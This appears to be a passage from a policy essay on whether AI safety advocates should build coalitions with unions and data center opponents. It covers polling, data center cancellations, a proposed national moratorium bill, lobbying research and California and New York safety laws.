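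Limits on data centers, however, divide unions. A safety group that endorsed a moratorium would please the graduate employees in Michigan and oppose the electricians, who have more members, more money and more work at stake. Even demanding standards carries some risk. The alliance says it wants standards, but building trades unions fought an Illinois proposal that would have required data centers, among other things, to supply their own energy. The unions seem willing to accept rules about how companies build data centers, as long as the rules don't much reduce how many get built.

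AI safety advocates may collide with these unions even if they never mention water or electricity. An advocate who wants companies to stop training larger models is in effect asking for fewer data centers. OpenAI told Axios that it would need 20 percent more tradespeople than exist today to reach its goal of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and a long pause in training would remove much of the reason to hire them. Not mentioning production harms protects relations with the building trades only if advocates mainly demand something like model testing or independent audits, which a construction union can support or ignore without losing work.

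The need for workers also gives the unions some power over AI companies. Jacobin argues that public hostility to AI puts unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. A safety group could ask them to add independent testing of models to that list. The unions would have little reason to agree unless it helped them win something for their members, but the group would lose nothing by asking. If it asked the same unions to support a moratorium, it would be asking the electricians around Washington to give up as much as half their working hours.

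## Effects on relations with data center opponents

Opponents of data centers often make false claims about water and electricity, and some AI safety advocates correct them in public. The best known is Andy Masley, a blogger and effective altruist who worries about catastrophic risk but is known for arguing that popular claims about AI's environmental impact are false. The objection first requires that audiences notice such statements. This is easier to establish for data center opponents than for the general public because the corrections are easy to see, although nobody knows how many residents have come across them.

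### How much electricity and water AI uses

The figures for one prompt, one site and the whole country differ so much that either side can choose a true one that misleads.

In August 2025, Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a microwave oven uses in a second, and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. Google has an interest in a low figure, and long tasks such as writing a program use far more. Google also left out the water that power plants evaporate to supply the electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a U.S. government research center, estimated that in 2023 this water came to about 12 liters for every liter that data centers used directly. At that ratio, a prompt would need about 3.4 milliliters in total, less than a teaspoon. The popular claim that each prompt takes a bottle of water is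 therefore more than a hundred times too high for ordinary use.

The same laboratory estimated that all data centers nationwide used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American consumption, and projected that their share would reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. These figures include video streaming, online shopping and other services that don't need AI. Data centers' water use, unlike their electricity use, is mostly not a national problem. They used about 66 billion liters on site in 2023, and Understanding AI points out that their water use is small compared with that of factories, farms or leisure.

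A single data center can have a large effect locally. A campus that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes. Its water use depends on the cooling system, and the same amount can matter more in one town than in another. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers took more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Telling residents there that data centers use a tiny share of the nation's water is accurate but doesn't address their concern about the city's supply.

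Masley has traced some of the false claims to their origins. One claim is that data centers have raised household electricity bills by 267 percent. He found that the number came from the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. Another comes from a *New York Times* headline about taps that ran dry when Meta built next door. A hurried reader would conclude that the finished data center had used up the water, but the story was about its construction.

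The evidence that data centers raise electricity prices is better. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will increase wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, since wholesale power is only part of a bill. But utilities sometimes also charge all their customers for the new equipment that data centers need.

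Air pollution is a serious harm where a data center burns gas on site. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines to power its Colossus data center in Memphis. Masley considers this one of the biggest real problems with any data center of the last few years. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that residents near data centers also complain of a constant low-frequency hum, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes a Michigan site in trouble for making noise day and night. TechRadar also reports that Meta contaminated the water system of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with bacteria, a harm unrelated to how much water AI uses. These cases show that local harms can be severe, but not how common they are.

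### Who opposes data centers, and why

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a township of about 8,000 residents where such meetings usually draw about three people. More than a hundred spoke against a data center reportedly meant for Meta, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. One organizer told a local paper that the crowd ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The developer later withdrew the project.

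The opposition also has roots in the environmental justice movement, which fights efforts to put polluting industry in poor and nonwhite neighborhoods. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current struggle to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged xAI over its emissions and the lack of public oversight. These groups want protection from the pollution and a say in whether anyone builds such facilities near them. Conservative areas have joined in too. In reliably Republican Montgomery County, Missouri, residents sued the county to stop an Amazon data center, even though the White House had celebrated a Google project across from it.

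Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states three months later. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, called for a nationwide moratorium, and more than 500 organizations have since joined the call.

Only 8 percent of people who oppose data centers knew of one near their home, according to a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most opponents have probably formed their views from news stories, social media and their electricity bills, so false claims could matter a good deal.

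Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear power plant. The best evidence on opponents' reasons comes from April, when Gallup asked a separate sample to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, and about a fifth each mentioned the quality of local life and economic costs such as higher bills.

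Few opponents mentioned AI itself. Gallup put 14 percent of them in a category for negative views of AI and 13 percent in one for specific concerns about it. Masley notes that the same people could be in both, so the total is between 14 and 27 percent. These categories would include people who dislike chatbots or fear for their jobs, as well as anyone worried about catastrophe. Masley finds almost nothing in the answers that resembles the concerns of AI safety.

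Closed questions give a different impression. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgment. Close to 80 percent of opponents said they had considered all five. This suggests that many opponents are willing to connect data centers with AI development, even if they wouldn't bring it up themselves. It doesn't show that AI was important to them, because people tend to agree that they considered something when a researcher suggests it.

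A May 2026 survey of 4,118 registered voters by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, found that more than half held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices, and nearly half were pessimistic about what AI would do to their own lives. In the Milltown poll, according to Fortune (2026), 67 percent pointed to energy bills, 59 percent to the prospect that corporations would keep most of the gains from AI, and about half were concerned about the local environment. The complaint about corporate gains resembles many AI safety advocates' worry about the concentration of power, but neither poll asked about losing control of AI.

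Growing fear of AI also does not explain the recent rise in opposition to data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, to 61 percent in the summer of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at about 39 percent.

### What the opposition has achieved

Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap's count of projects that developers canceled after local opposition: two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (October 2026) reported that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of planned investment so far that year, about half of it between July and September. Developers canceled about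 half of the projects that met local opposition.

Another tracker, Data Center Watch, includes delays and found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A third, Relae, counted only 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Heatmap considers its own total an undercount, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. But developers can also try again elsewhere after a cancellation. One withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar data center about a hundred miles to the north. The largest technology companies still expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026.

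On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored new limits in 40 of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* found that many of these limits were narrower than the bans and halts Mother Jones describes. Several apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days. A 25-megawatt threshold still rules out the gigawatt campuses that AI companies want most, which are 40 times that size.

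State governments have also acted. New York has a one-year moratorium, and Texas paused construction until officials can study the effects on communities, water and the power grid. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, intends to halt new projects until the state has better safeguards. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that data centers featured in Democratic platforms in Texas at every level of the ballot. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election, though the economy and dislike of the president were surely major reasons.

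Data center opponents can offer AI safety advocates large numbers of voters in both parties who turn up, which the advocates mostly lack. The largest AI safety protest in American history, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people, fewer than attended a zoning meeting in Howell Township.

### The argument for correcting false claims

Masley has considered whether he should keep quiet for the sake of AI safety. He says he is unsure, but has leaned toward thinking that the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. His argument concerns honesty and the backlash's effect on AI policy.

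Masley argues that AI safety advocates need to be honest partly because they ask people to believe something strange. The claim that machines may soon be able to overpower humanity sounds like science fiction, and listeners can't check it the way they can check a claim about data centers' water use. If advocates repeat or exploit a figure they know is false because it is useful, a careful listener has good reason to doubt them about superintelligence too. Masley adds that bad arguments attract people who don't mind bad arguments, which would be a problem for a movement that depends on judgment under great uncertainty.

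He also thinks environmental myths make people underestimate AI. In his experience, people who believe that a prompt is very wasteful often avoid chatbots, so they never see how quickly the systems improve. It is also hard to believe both that a prompt wastes energy on nonsense and that it does something powerful enough to be dangerous. This is plausible, but it rests on his own conversations. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already think AI is useless have more reason to believe that it wastes water.

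He also worries that voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as the toughest on AI, and one who wants to regulate the models as a friend of the industry. Once a politician has voted for a moratorium, in his view, a second bill on model testing may seem unnecessary. He concedes that the public could get both, but doubts that voters think about AI enough to insist on both.

Opposition to data centers may also make AI harder to regulate. Masley points out that training the most advanced models takes a few enormous campuses, which regulators can easily see. If opposition forces companies to spread their computers among smaller buildings or move them abroad, governments will find it harder to know who is training what. He doesn't claim that this has happened yet.

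### How much a state ban would slow AI

Some AI safety advocates might still welcome any data center ban, since fewer data centers should slow progress toward dangerous systems. Masley thinks the gain is tiny. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere.

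Masley passes the estimate on without the reasoning behind it, but a simple calculation shows what would produce such a low number:

delay = length of the ban × share of new AI computing power that it blocks × percent by which progress slows when new computing power falls by one percent

Suppose the state would have hosted 2 percent of the new computing power, an even share among 50 states. If progress slowed in proportion to the loss, the delay over a year would be 2 percent of 8,760 hours, which is 175 hours, or about a week. For the delay to be 5 to 10 hours, progress would have to slow by only 0.03 to 0.06 percent for each percent of computing power lost.

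That could be right if nearly all of the blocked data centers would have run finished models for customers. Masley argues that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that to his knowledge no local ban has affected any of them. On this view, bans make AI slower and more expensive for the public but don't affect the most dangerous work.

The delay depends heavily on which state bans data centers. If Texas would have hosted 15 percent of the new computing power, a ban there would cause a delay of two or three days under the same assumptions, or nearly eight weeks if progress slowed in proportion to the lost computing power. A ban that stopped one of the main training campuses would cause a longer delay than the campus's share of computing power suggests. In every case, the delay is shorter if companies build elsewhere. Masley's conclusion therefore holds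 for a ban in one ordinary state, where even a proportional slowdown would cause a delay of only a week. It's less certain for long bans in several large states at once.

He makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. But even if the delay is very small, the calculation shows only that advocates would gain little from the bans themselves, not whether they would gain from allying with the people who want them.

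### What a true correction can leave out

Another effective altruist, who wants AI safety to become a mass movement, argues that correcting people about data centers does AI safety much more harm than good. Even when the corrections are well meant, the public hears that ordinary people are being ignorant again and that experts have come to guide them. The writer still thinks safety advocates should correct misconceptions, but that they should also make clear they haven't ignored the larger complaint that the companies care nothing for the towns they build in and face very few rules.

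Neither of the two wants safety groups to spread false figures, and Masley says that to his knowledge none do. He says most of the groups he knows will patiently explain the problem with the water claims if someone asks, and he advises his readers to treat opponents as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question. The two disagree about whether advocates should volunteer corrections and what else they should say when they do.

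A correction can be judged by whether it is true, whether it sounds respectful, and whether it acknowledges the person's other complaints, but people in this dispute often consider only one of these. Masley's corrections on bills and bottles of water are accurate as far as anyone can tell. His tone varies, and he calls the statistics "goofy" and the backlash more or less "a minor mass moral panic." Readers who already agree with him may enjoy this, but someone who has spent six months at zoning meetings probably won't.

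The third test matters most for an alliance. If a resident says that a data center will drain the town's wells and that the county agreed to it in secret, an advocate who replies only that the wells are safe may be right about the water but hasn't addressed the secrecy. Residents in many places complain that they learned of a project after officials had agreed to it, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois has asked his legislature to regulate the nondisclosure agreements that data center companies use. An advocate could correct the water claim and still acknowledge that the higher bills are real and that the county should have told people.

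Masley acknowledges some real harms, such as those in Memphis, but he also believes that most towns would choose to allow data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. An organization that says this is doing more than correcting facts. It is siding with the developer on the main question, whether the town should allow the data center. It might be right, but local opponents are unlikely to see it as neutral.

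Critics suspect his motives. One of his readers complained that much of the response to him is people calling him a shill for billionaires. That fits the guess that people trust AI safety advocates less when they associate them with the industry. But we don't know whether his critics include organizers who might otherwise have worked with a safety group, or only people who argue about AI online.

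We also don't know whether corrections persuade anyone. Masley cited a survey as evidence that support for a data center rose 31 points when voters learned that it would recycle its water. A commenter pointed out that the survey had only found that 31 percent of people became more supportive, and Masley publicly withdrew the point. The retraction exemplified the honesty he recommends, but it also removed his best evidence that facts about water change people's minds.

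The experiment described earlier, on an invented safety group, could settle part of this question at little cost if researchers added two versions. In one, the spokesperson would correct a false claim about water. In the other, the spokesperson would make the same correction but also acknowledge the higher bills and the secrecy. If trust falls only in the first version, advocates can keep correcting false claims as long as they also acknowledge the true ones. If it falls equally in both, they will have to choose between correcting false claims and keeping allies.

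### A bill that joins survival, jobs and local costs

The most ambitious attempt to unite these causes so far is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him and introduced a House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

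The bill would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation." The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that would keep the ban in place until a new law expressly ended it. That law would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI doesn't harm communities or the environment, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

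The bill's sponsors give catastrophic risk a prominent place. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), opens its findings with industry leaders' warnings of catastrophic consequences. It quotes Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on the loss of entry-level office jobs. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the purpose as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity," wording that an AI safety group might use.

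The bill would give people who live near a planned data center an immediate halt to construction. It would give unions, child safety campaigners and AI safety advocates bargaining power, because AI companies would have to accept a law before they could build again. Futerman's early case for a coalition relied on shared goals and lacked this exchange of support. The bill also comes close to Masley's exception because it is national and limits exports, although he had in mind controls strict enough to keep China from catching up.

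A weakness of the exchange is that once the moratorium was in force, many data center opponents would have what they wanted, and a law on AI models that ended the moratorium would take that away. They might do best if Congress never agreed on such a law. AI safety advocates would want the law, and the companies would too if it were mild enough. The bill also doesn't guarantee a strong law, because a later Congress can end the moratorium on any terms. The building trades unions, whose members would lose the work, would fight the moratorium throughout.

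When the bill was introduced, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The midterms have improved its chances somewhat. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium in mid-November. A week earlier, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had urged fellow Republicans to support a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

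The bill is still far from becoming law. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there, and President Trump, who has promised to make the United States the "AI capital of the world," can veto it.

Public support for a moratorium on new data centers depends partly on how pollsters ask about it. In Heatmap's poll in May, 66 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans supported a national halt. In the Milltown poll, 49 percent supported a moratorium, 16 percent opposed one, and 27 percent said they were neither for nor against. Few people firmly oppose the idea, but many supporters may not feel strongly about it. Both polls covered only data centers, not the safety law that is supposed to follow.

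### Whether data center opponents would support rules on AI models

Many data center opponents probably already want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 61 percent of people opposed a local data center and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even with the least possible overlap, 29 percent of the sample would hold both views. That is nearly half of the data center opponents, and the true share is probably much higher. But "regulation" could mean protecting children, jobs or privacy, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to support it.

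In the same survey, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who wanted more AI regulation did not change. This does not support Masley's fear that demands to restrict data centers will crowd out demands for AI rules, though no politician had yet met the data center demands nationally. It also does not support the hope that data center campaigns will lead people to care about the larger dangers of AI, at least over four months.

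Some leaders of the movement have gone further than their members. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an article from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, urged Democrats in October 2026 to support both a data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, where Musk's SpaceX has proposed a large data center, said her party's first steps should include pausing the development of advanced AI and banning superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Campaigners concerned mainly with water and power have thus adopted one of the most drastic demands made by AI safety advocates, even though some of those advocates publicly correct the campaigners' statistics.

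This counts against the strategic objection. If dismissing environmental harms had driven these groups away from AI safety policy, we would expect them to be reluctant to endorse its boldest demand. They may not associate the demand with the people who correct them, or they may find it useful against the same companies. Either way, they support the policy without having to trust its original advocates. But they might support a different version than AI safety advocates would choose, and there is no evidence so far that they would commit money or volunteers to it.

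Local groups are harder to win as allies. According to a *Wired* article cited by Understanding AI, many of the factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face virtually no opposition, which suggests that neighbors object to data centers and their effects more than to the industry. Once a group has stopped its local data center, its members may stop organizing. A safety advocate who asks for their help would need to offer something useful before then, such as an expert witness on the data center's purpose or advice on getting a company to disclose its plans.

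None of this evidence tests whether acknowledging the harms makes opponents more likely to cooperate. A safety organization could test this by asking local opposition groups to sign a letter to Congress in favor of safety tests for the most powerful models. A random third of the groups would get a letter about testing alone, another third would get one that also acknowledges the higher bills and the secrecy around data center deals, and the rest would get one that also demands public disclosure of those deals. With about 200 groups per version, the organization would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in signatures from 10 percent of groups to 20 percent. Data Center Watch lists 833 groups, enough for all three versions.

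## Whether wider coalitions have won more safety policy

The objection's fourth step is that any groups AI safety advocates have put off would have influenced policy. Two hundred signatures from data center opponents, or support from unions and ethics researchers, would help the advocates only if legislators acted differently as a result. Political scientists have studied whether lobbyists do better when they team up with unlikely partners, which is a similar question.

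### What unlikely partners add

If a business association and an environmental charity both want a bill, a politician can infer that its support probably extends beyond one interest. But the partners have to agree on a text, share the work and explain to their own members why they are helping an old opponent.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, tested when diversity helps a coalition more than it hurts. She examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and compared what each coalition wanted with what it got. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success than less diverse ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less success on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a law without broad support when many groups are watching, and that coalition partners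 have more reason to settle their differences when they face strong competition.

American agencies seem to respond differently. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied comments that groups signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not from bipartisan ones. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, and coalitions in general had more when an issue got little attention. This doesn't directly contradict Junk, because she asked how attention changes the value of diversity. Agency officials also aren't elected, so they may care less about a show of public support and more about information.

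Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, found that groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor were more likely to speak up for their most disadvantaged members when they lobbied in coalitions. But this advocacy was influential only in coalitions with certain features, including diverse members and money. A coalition between a safety institute and a young data workers' association with few staff would be diverse but short of money.

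In Congress, a diverse coalition may help most early in a bill's progress. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* points out that committee chairs have little time and prefer to spend it on bills that could advance. Different groups have ties to different districts. A teachers' union may reach one representative who has never heard of an AI safety institute, and a church may reach another.

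None of these studies assigned partners to coalitions at random. A popular proposal attracts many kinds of supporters and is more likely to pass, so some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from popularity. More importantly for the objection, Junk and Dwidar studied who belonged to a coalition rather than how many causes it took up, so their findings are not yet evidence that a broader agenda helps. If a teachers' union endorses model testing, the coalition becomes more diverse while the safety agenda stays as narrow as before.

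### Adding other causes to a bill

Climate advocates have faced a similar choice. Two survey experiments tested whether they gain support by adding economic and social policies to climate policy, and their conclusions differed.

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. Each person saw three pairs of climate packages and chose the package they preferred from each pair. The packages varied at random in their social program, economic program, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and party sponsors. Because the contents were random, comparing how often people chose packages with and without a minimum wage shows how the minimum wage affected support.

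| What the package included | Change in how often people chose it, in percentage points | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
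| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Similar to Democrats |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Similar to Democrats |

Health insurance and free college raised support most among Black and Hispanic Americans. In a second experiment with the same people, a requirement to close coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans.

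These numbers are gains in how often people chose one package over another, not in the share of people who support climate policy. People had to choose one package from each pair and couldn't reject both, so the average package won half the time. If the four economic options (including none) came up equally often, packages without an economic program won about 43 percent of their contests and those with a job guarantee about 55 percent. Someone who wants a job guarantee and doesn't care about the climate would add to that gain.

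Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked the question more directly in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In 2021 they had 2,521 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, rate four climate policies from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". One group saw the policies alone, and each of the other groups saw them combined with a particular kind of policy. Marshall and colleagues left out costs and party sponsors, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

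None of the additions raised support. Economic redistribution, which included unionized clean energy jobs, changed support by 0.00 (standard error 0.02), and better roads and railways changed it by −0.01. Social justice policies, such as a commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities, lowered it by 0.05. A pause in new environmental regulations, meant to attract conservatives, lowered it by 0.08. Adjacent answers were a third of a point apart, so a drop of 0.05 is equivalent to about one person in seven moving down one answer.

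The losses came from people who disliked the addition. Adding social justice lowered support by about 0.09 among conservatives and those who leaned conservative, without significantly raising it among liberals. Adding the pause in regulation lowered support by about 0.12 among liberals and did not raise it among conservatives. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a bill they dislike than to the part they like.

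This second experiment is the better guide for an AI safety group that wants to know whether more people will approve of its bill, because it measured approval. The first is more relevant when two bills compete. Neither concerned AI, so any lesson about the harms of producing AI is a guess. Better pay for data workers resembles the economic additions, which at least did not reduce support in either experiment. Advocates might lose conservatives if they present it mainly as racial or colonial justice. A rule that stops utilities from charging households for data center equipment looks more promising, since household energy costs had the largest effects in the first experiment.

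But these were experiments on voters, and safety bills usually fail or lose provisions in negotiations that few voters follow. Real cases are harder to interpret but more relevant.

### Safety laws in California and New York

The main cases are three state bills, a vote in the U.S. Senate, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and two international summits. The table compares them on the same questions.

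| Case | Who joined | Production harms among the demands | What was won | What else explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Actors' union, youth and economic justice groups | No | Passed the legislature, then vetoed | Industry opposition and one governor's judgment |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Youth and economic justice groups, later Anthropic | No | Law on transparency | Weaker duties and an expert report the governor had requested |
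| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Parents, technology critics | No | Law, after cuts | California's law as a model, industry pressure |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | State officials of both parties, unions, child safety groups, musicians | Marginal | Ban on state laws removed, 99 to 1 | States defending their own powers |
| Future of Life Institute declaration, March 2026 | Unions, faith groups, conservatives, progressives | No | Shared principles, no law | Broad wording |
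| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers | No | Declaration on frontier risks, work on testing | British government's priorities |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Wider range of governments and civil society | Environment, yes | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | French investment goals, new American government |

SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and undergo yearly audits. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and the Economic Security Project, which works on economic inequality. SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred Hollywood figures also supported it. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, so it offered something to people who weren't worried about catastrophe. Its safety requirements didn't cover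 data workers or the power and water that data centers use.

This coalition was wide enough to get the bill through both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress had opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether companies used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. In a sense, he thought the bill was too narrow, and AI ethics researchers also care about how companies use AI. But the harms he thought it missed were harms from AI's behavior, and he didn't ask for rules on data work or electricity.

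It is unclear whether support from more unions would have persuaded Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risk. Twelve days before he vetoed it, he signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which limit the use of digital copies of performers. The union evidently had influence on a subject central to its members. A year later, however, he vetoed SB 7, a bill sponsored by the state's labor federation that would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire people. If the federation couldn't get his signature for its own AI bill, its support might not have saved SB 1047. But SB 7 and SB 1047 affected different businesses, and a governor may give more weight to a union when he is already undecided.

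SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, but he left out the earlier bill's requirements that developers undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The simplest explanation for its passage is that it required less of developers than SB 1047. There is little sign that a much wider coalition made the difference, since Encode and the Economic Security Project's California branch sponsored SB 53, and they or their sister organizations had also sponsored SB 1047.

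New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and about 150 parents later asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. Shortly after their request, in December, she signed it with lawmakers' agreement to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

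The two laws suggest that allies may affect a safety law's strength more than its chance of passing. If the state's largest unions had told Hochul that they cared about the original fines, she might have settled on a higher figure. A gain like that is the most plausible form of the fourth step. But no one has shown that those unions stayed out because of data workers or data centers, and they may have had other bills to pass.

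### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

The most lopsided victory was over a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, which AI safety advocates opposed. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and in the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal money for broadband. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child safety groups and conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Musicians in Tennessee feared it would block enforcement of a state law that protects their voices from AI imitation.

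Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for children and artists. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to strike the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

The senators agreed less than the count suggests. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. State AI laws soon faced another threat when President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

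Still, the campaign against the ban shows that a coalition can be very broad without many shared demands. An attorney general who prosecutes fraud, a songwriter in Nashville and a researcher worried about bioweapons didn't have to agree on what an AI law should contain, because each had a state law to protect or hoped for one. Some critics also warned that states might lose the power to limit pollution from data centers, but Blackburn spoke about children and artists.

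Safety advocates benefited from allies they hadn't won over with any position on production harms, but those allies might well have defeated the ban without the safety advocates. It is easier to block a proposal than to pass one, because opponents only have to agree on what they don't want. The Senate vote is therefore weak evidence of whether the same groups would unite behind a law on model testing.

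### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Many of these groups came together again in 2026 in a declaration of what they did want, which came from a meeting in New Orleans in late January. Hardin (2026) of the Future of Life Institute announced it on March 4 in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, as the work of faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organizations. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles, but the published text has 33.

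None of the 33 principles mentions data workers, energy, water, pollution or data centers. Two come close to addressing labor, but both are about the effects of finished systems. One calls for broad sharing of the prosperity AI creates, and the other requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work. The principle closest to addressing a harm of production gives people the right to remove their personal data from training sets, which concerns how companies make AI but not the people they pay to make it.

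The signatories kept strong demands about catastrophic risk. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. They also want off-switches and a ban on systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Their other demands concern children, addiction, privacy, monopolies and the criminal liability of executives.

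*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of labor and environmental groups, even though it doesn't mention data workers' conditions or the environment. According to the list on the coalition's website, the organizations that signed include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. TechEquity, which helped produce the survey of American data workers and objects to their conditions, also signed, as did the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and the Arizona Green Party. The individual signatories include Max Tegmark and Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute.

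If the objection is right, AI safety should be losing people like these. At least some of them will join a safety group's coalition that leaves out production harms, provided it addresses other issues they care about. But the declaration doesn't belittle production harms, so it isn't evidence of how these people would react to public dismissal of those harms.

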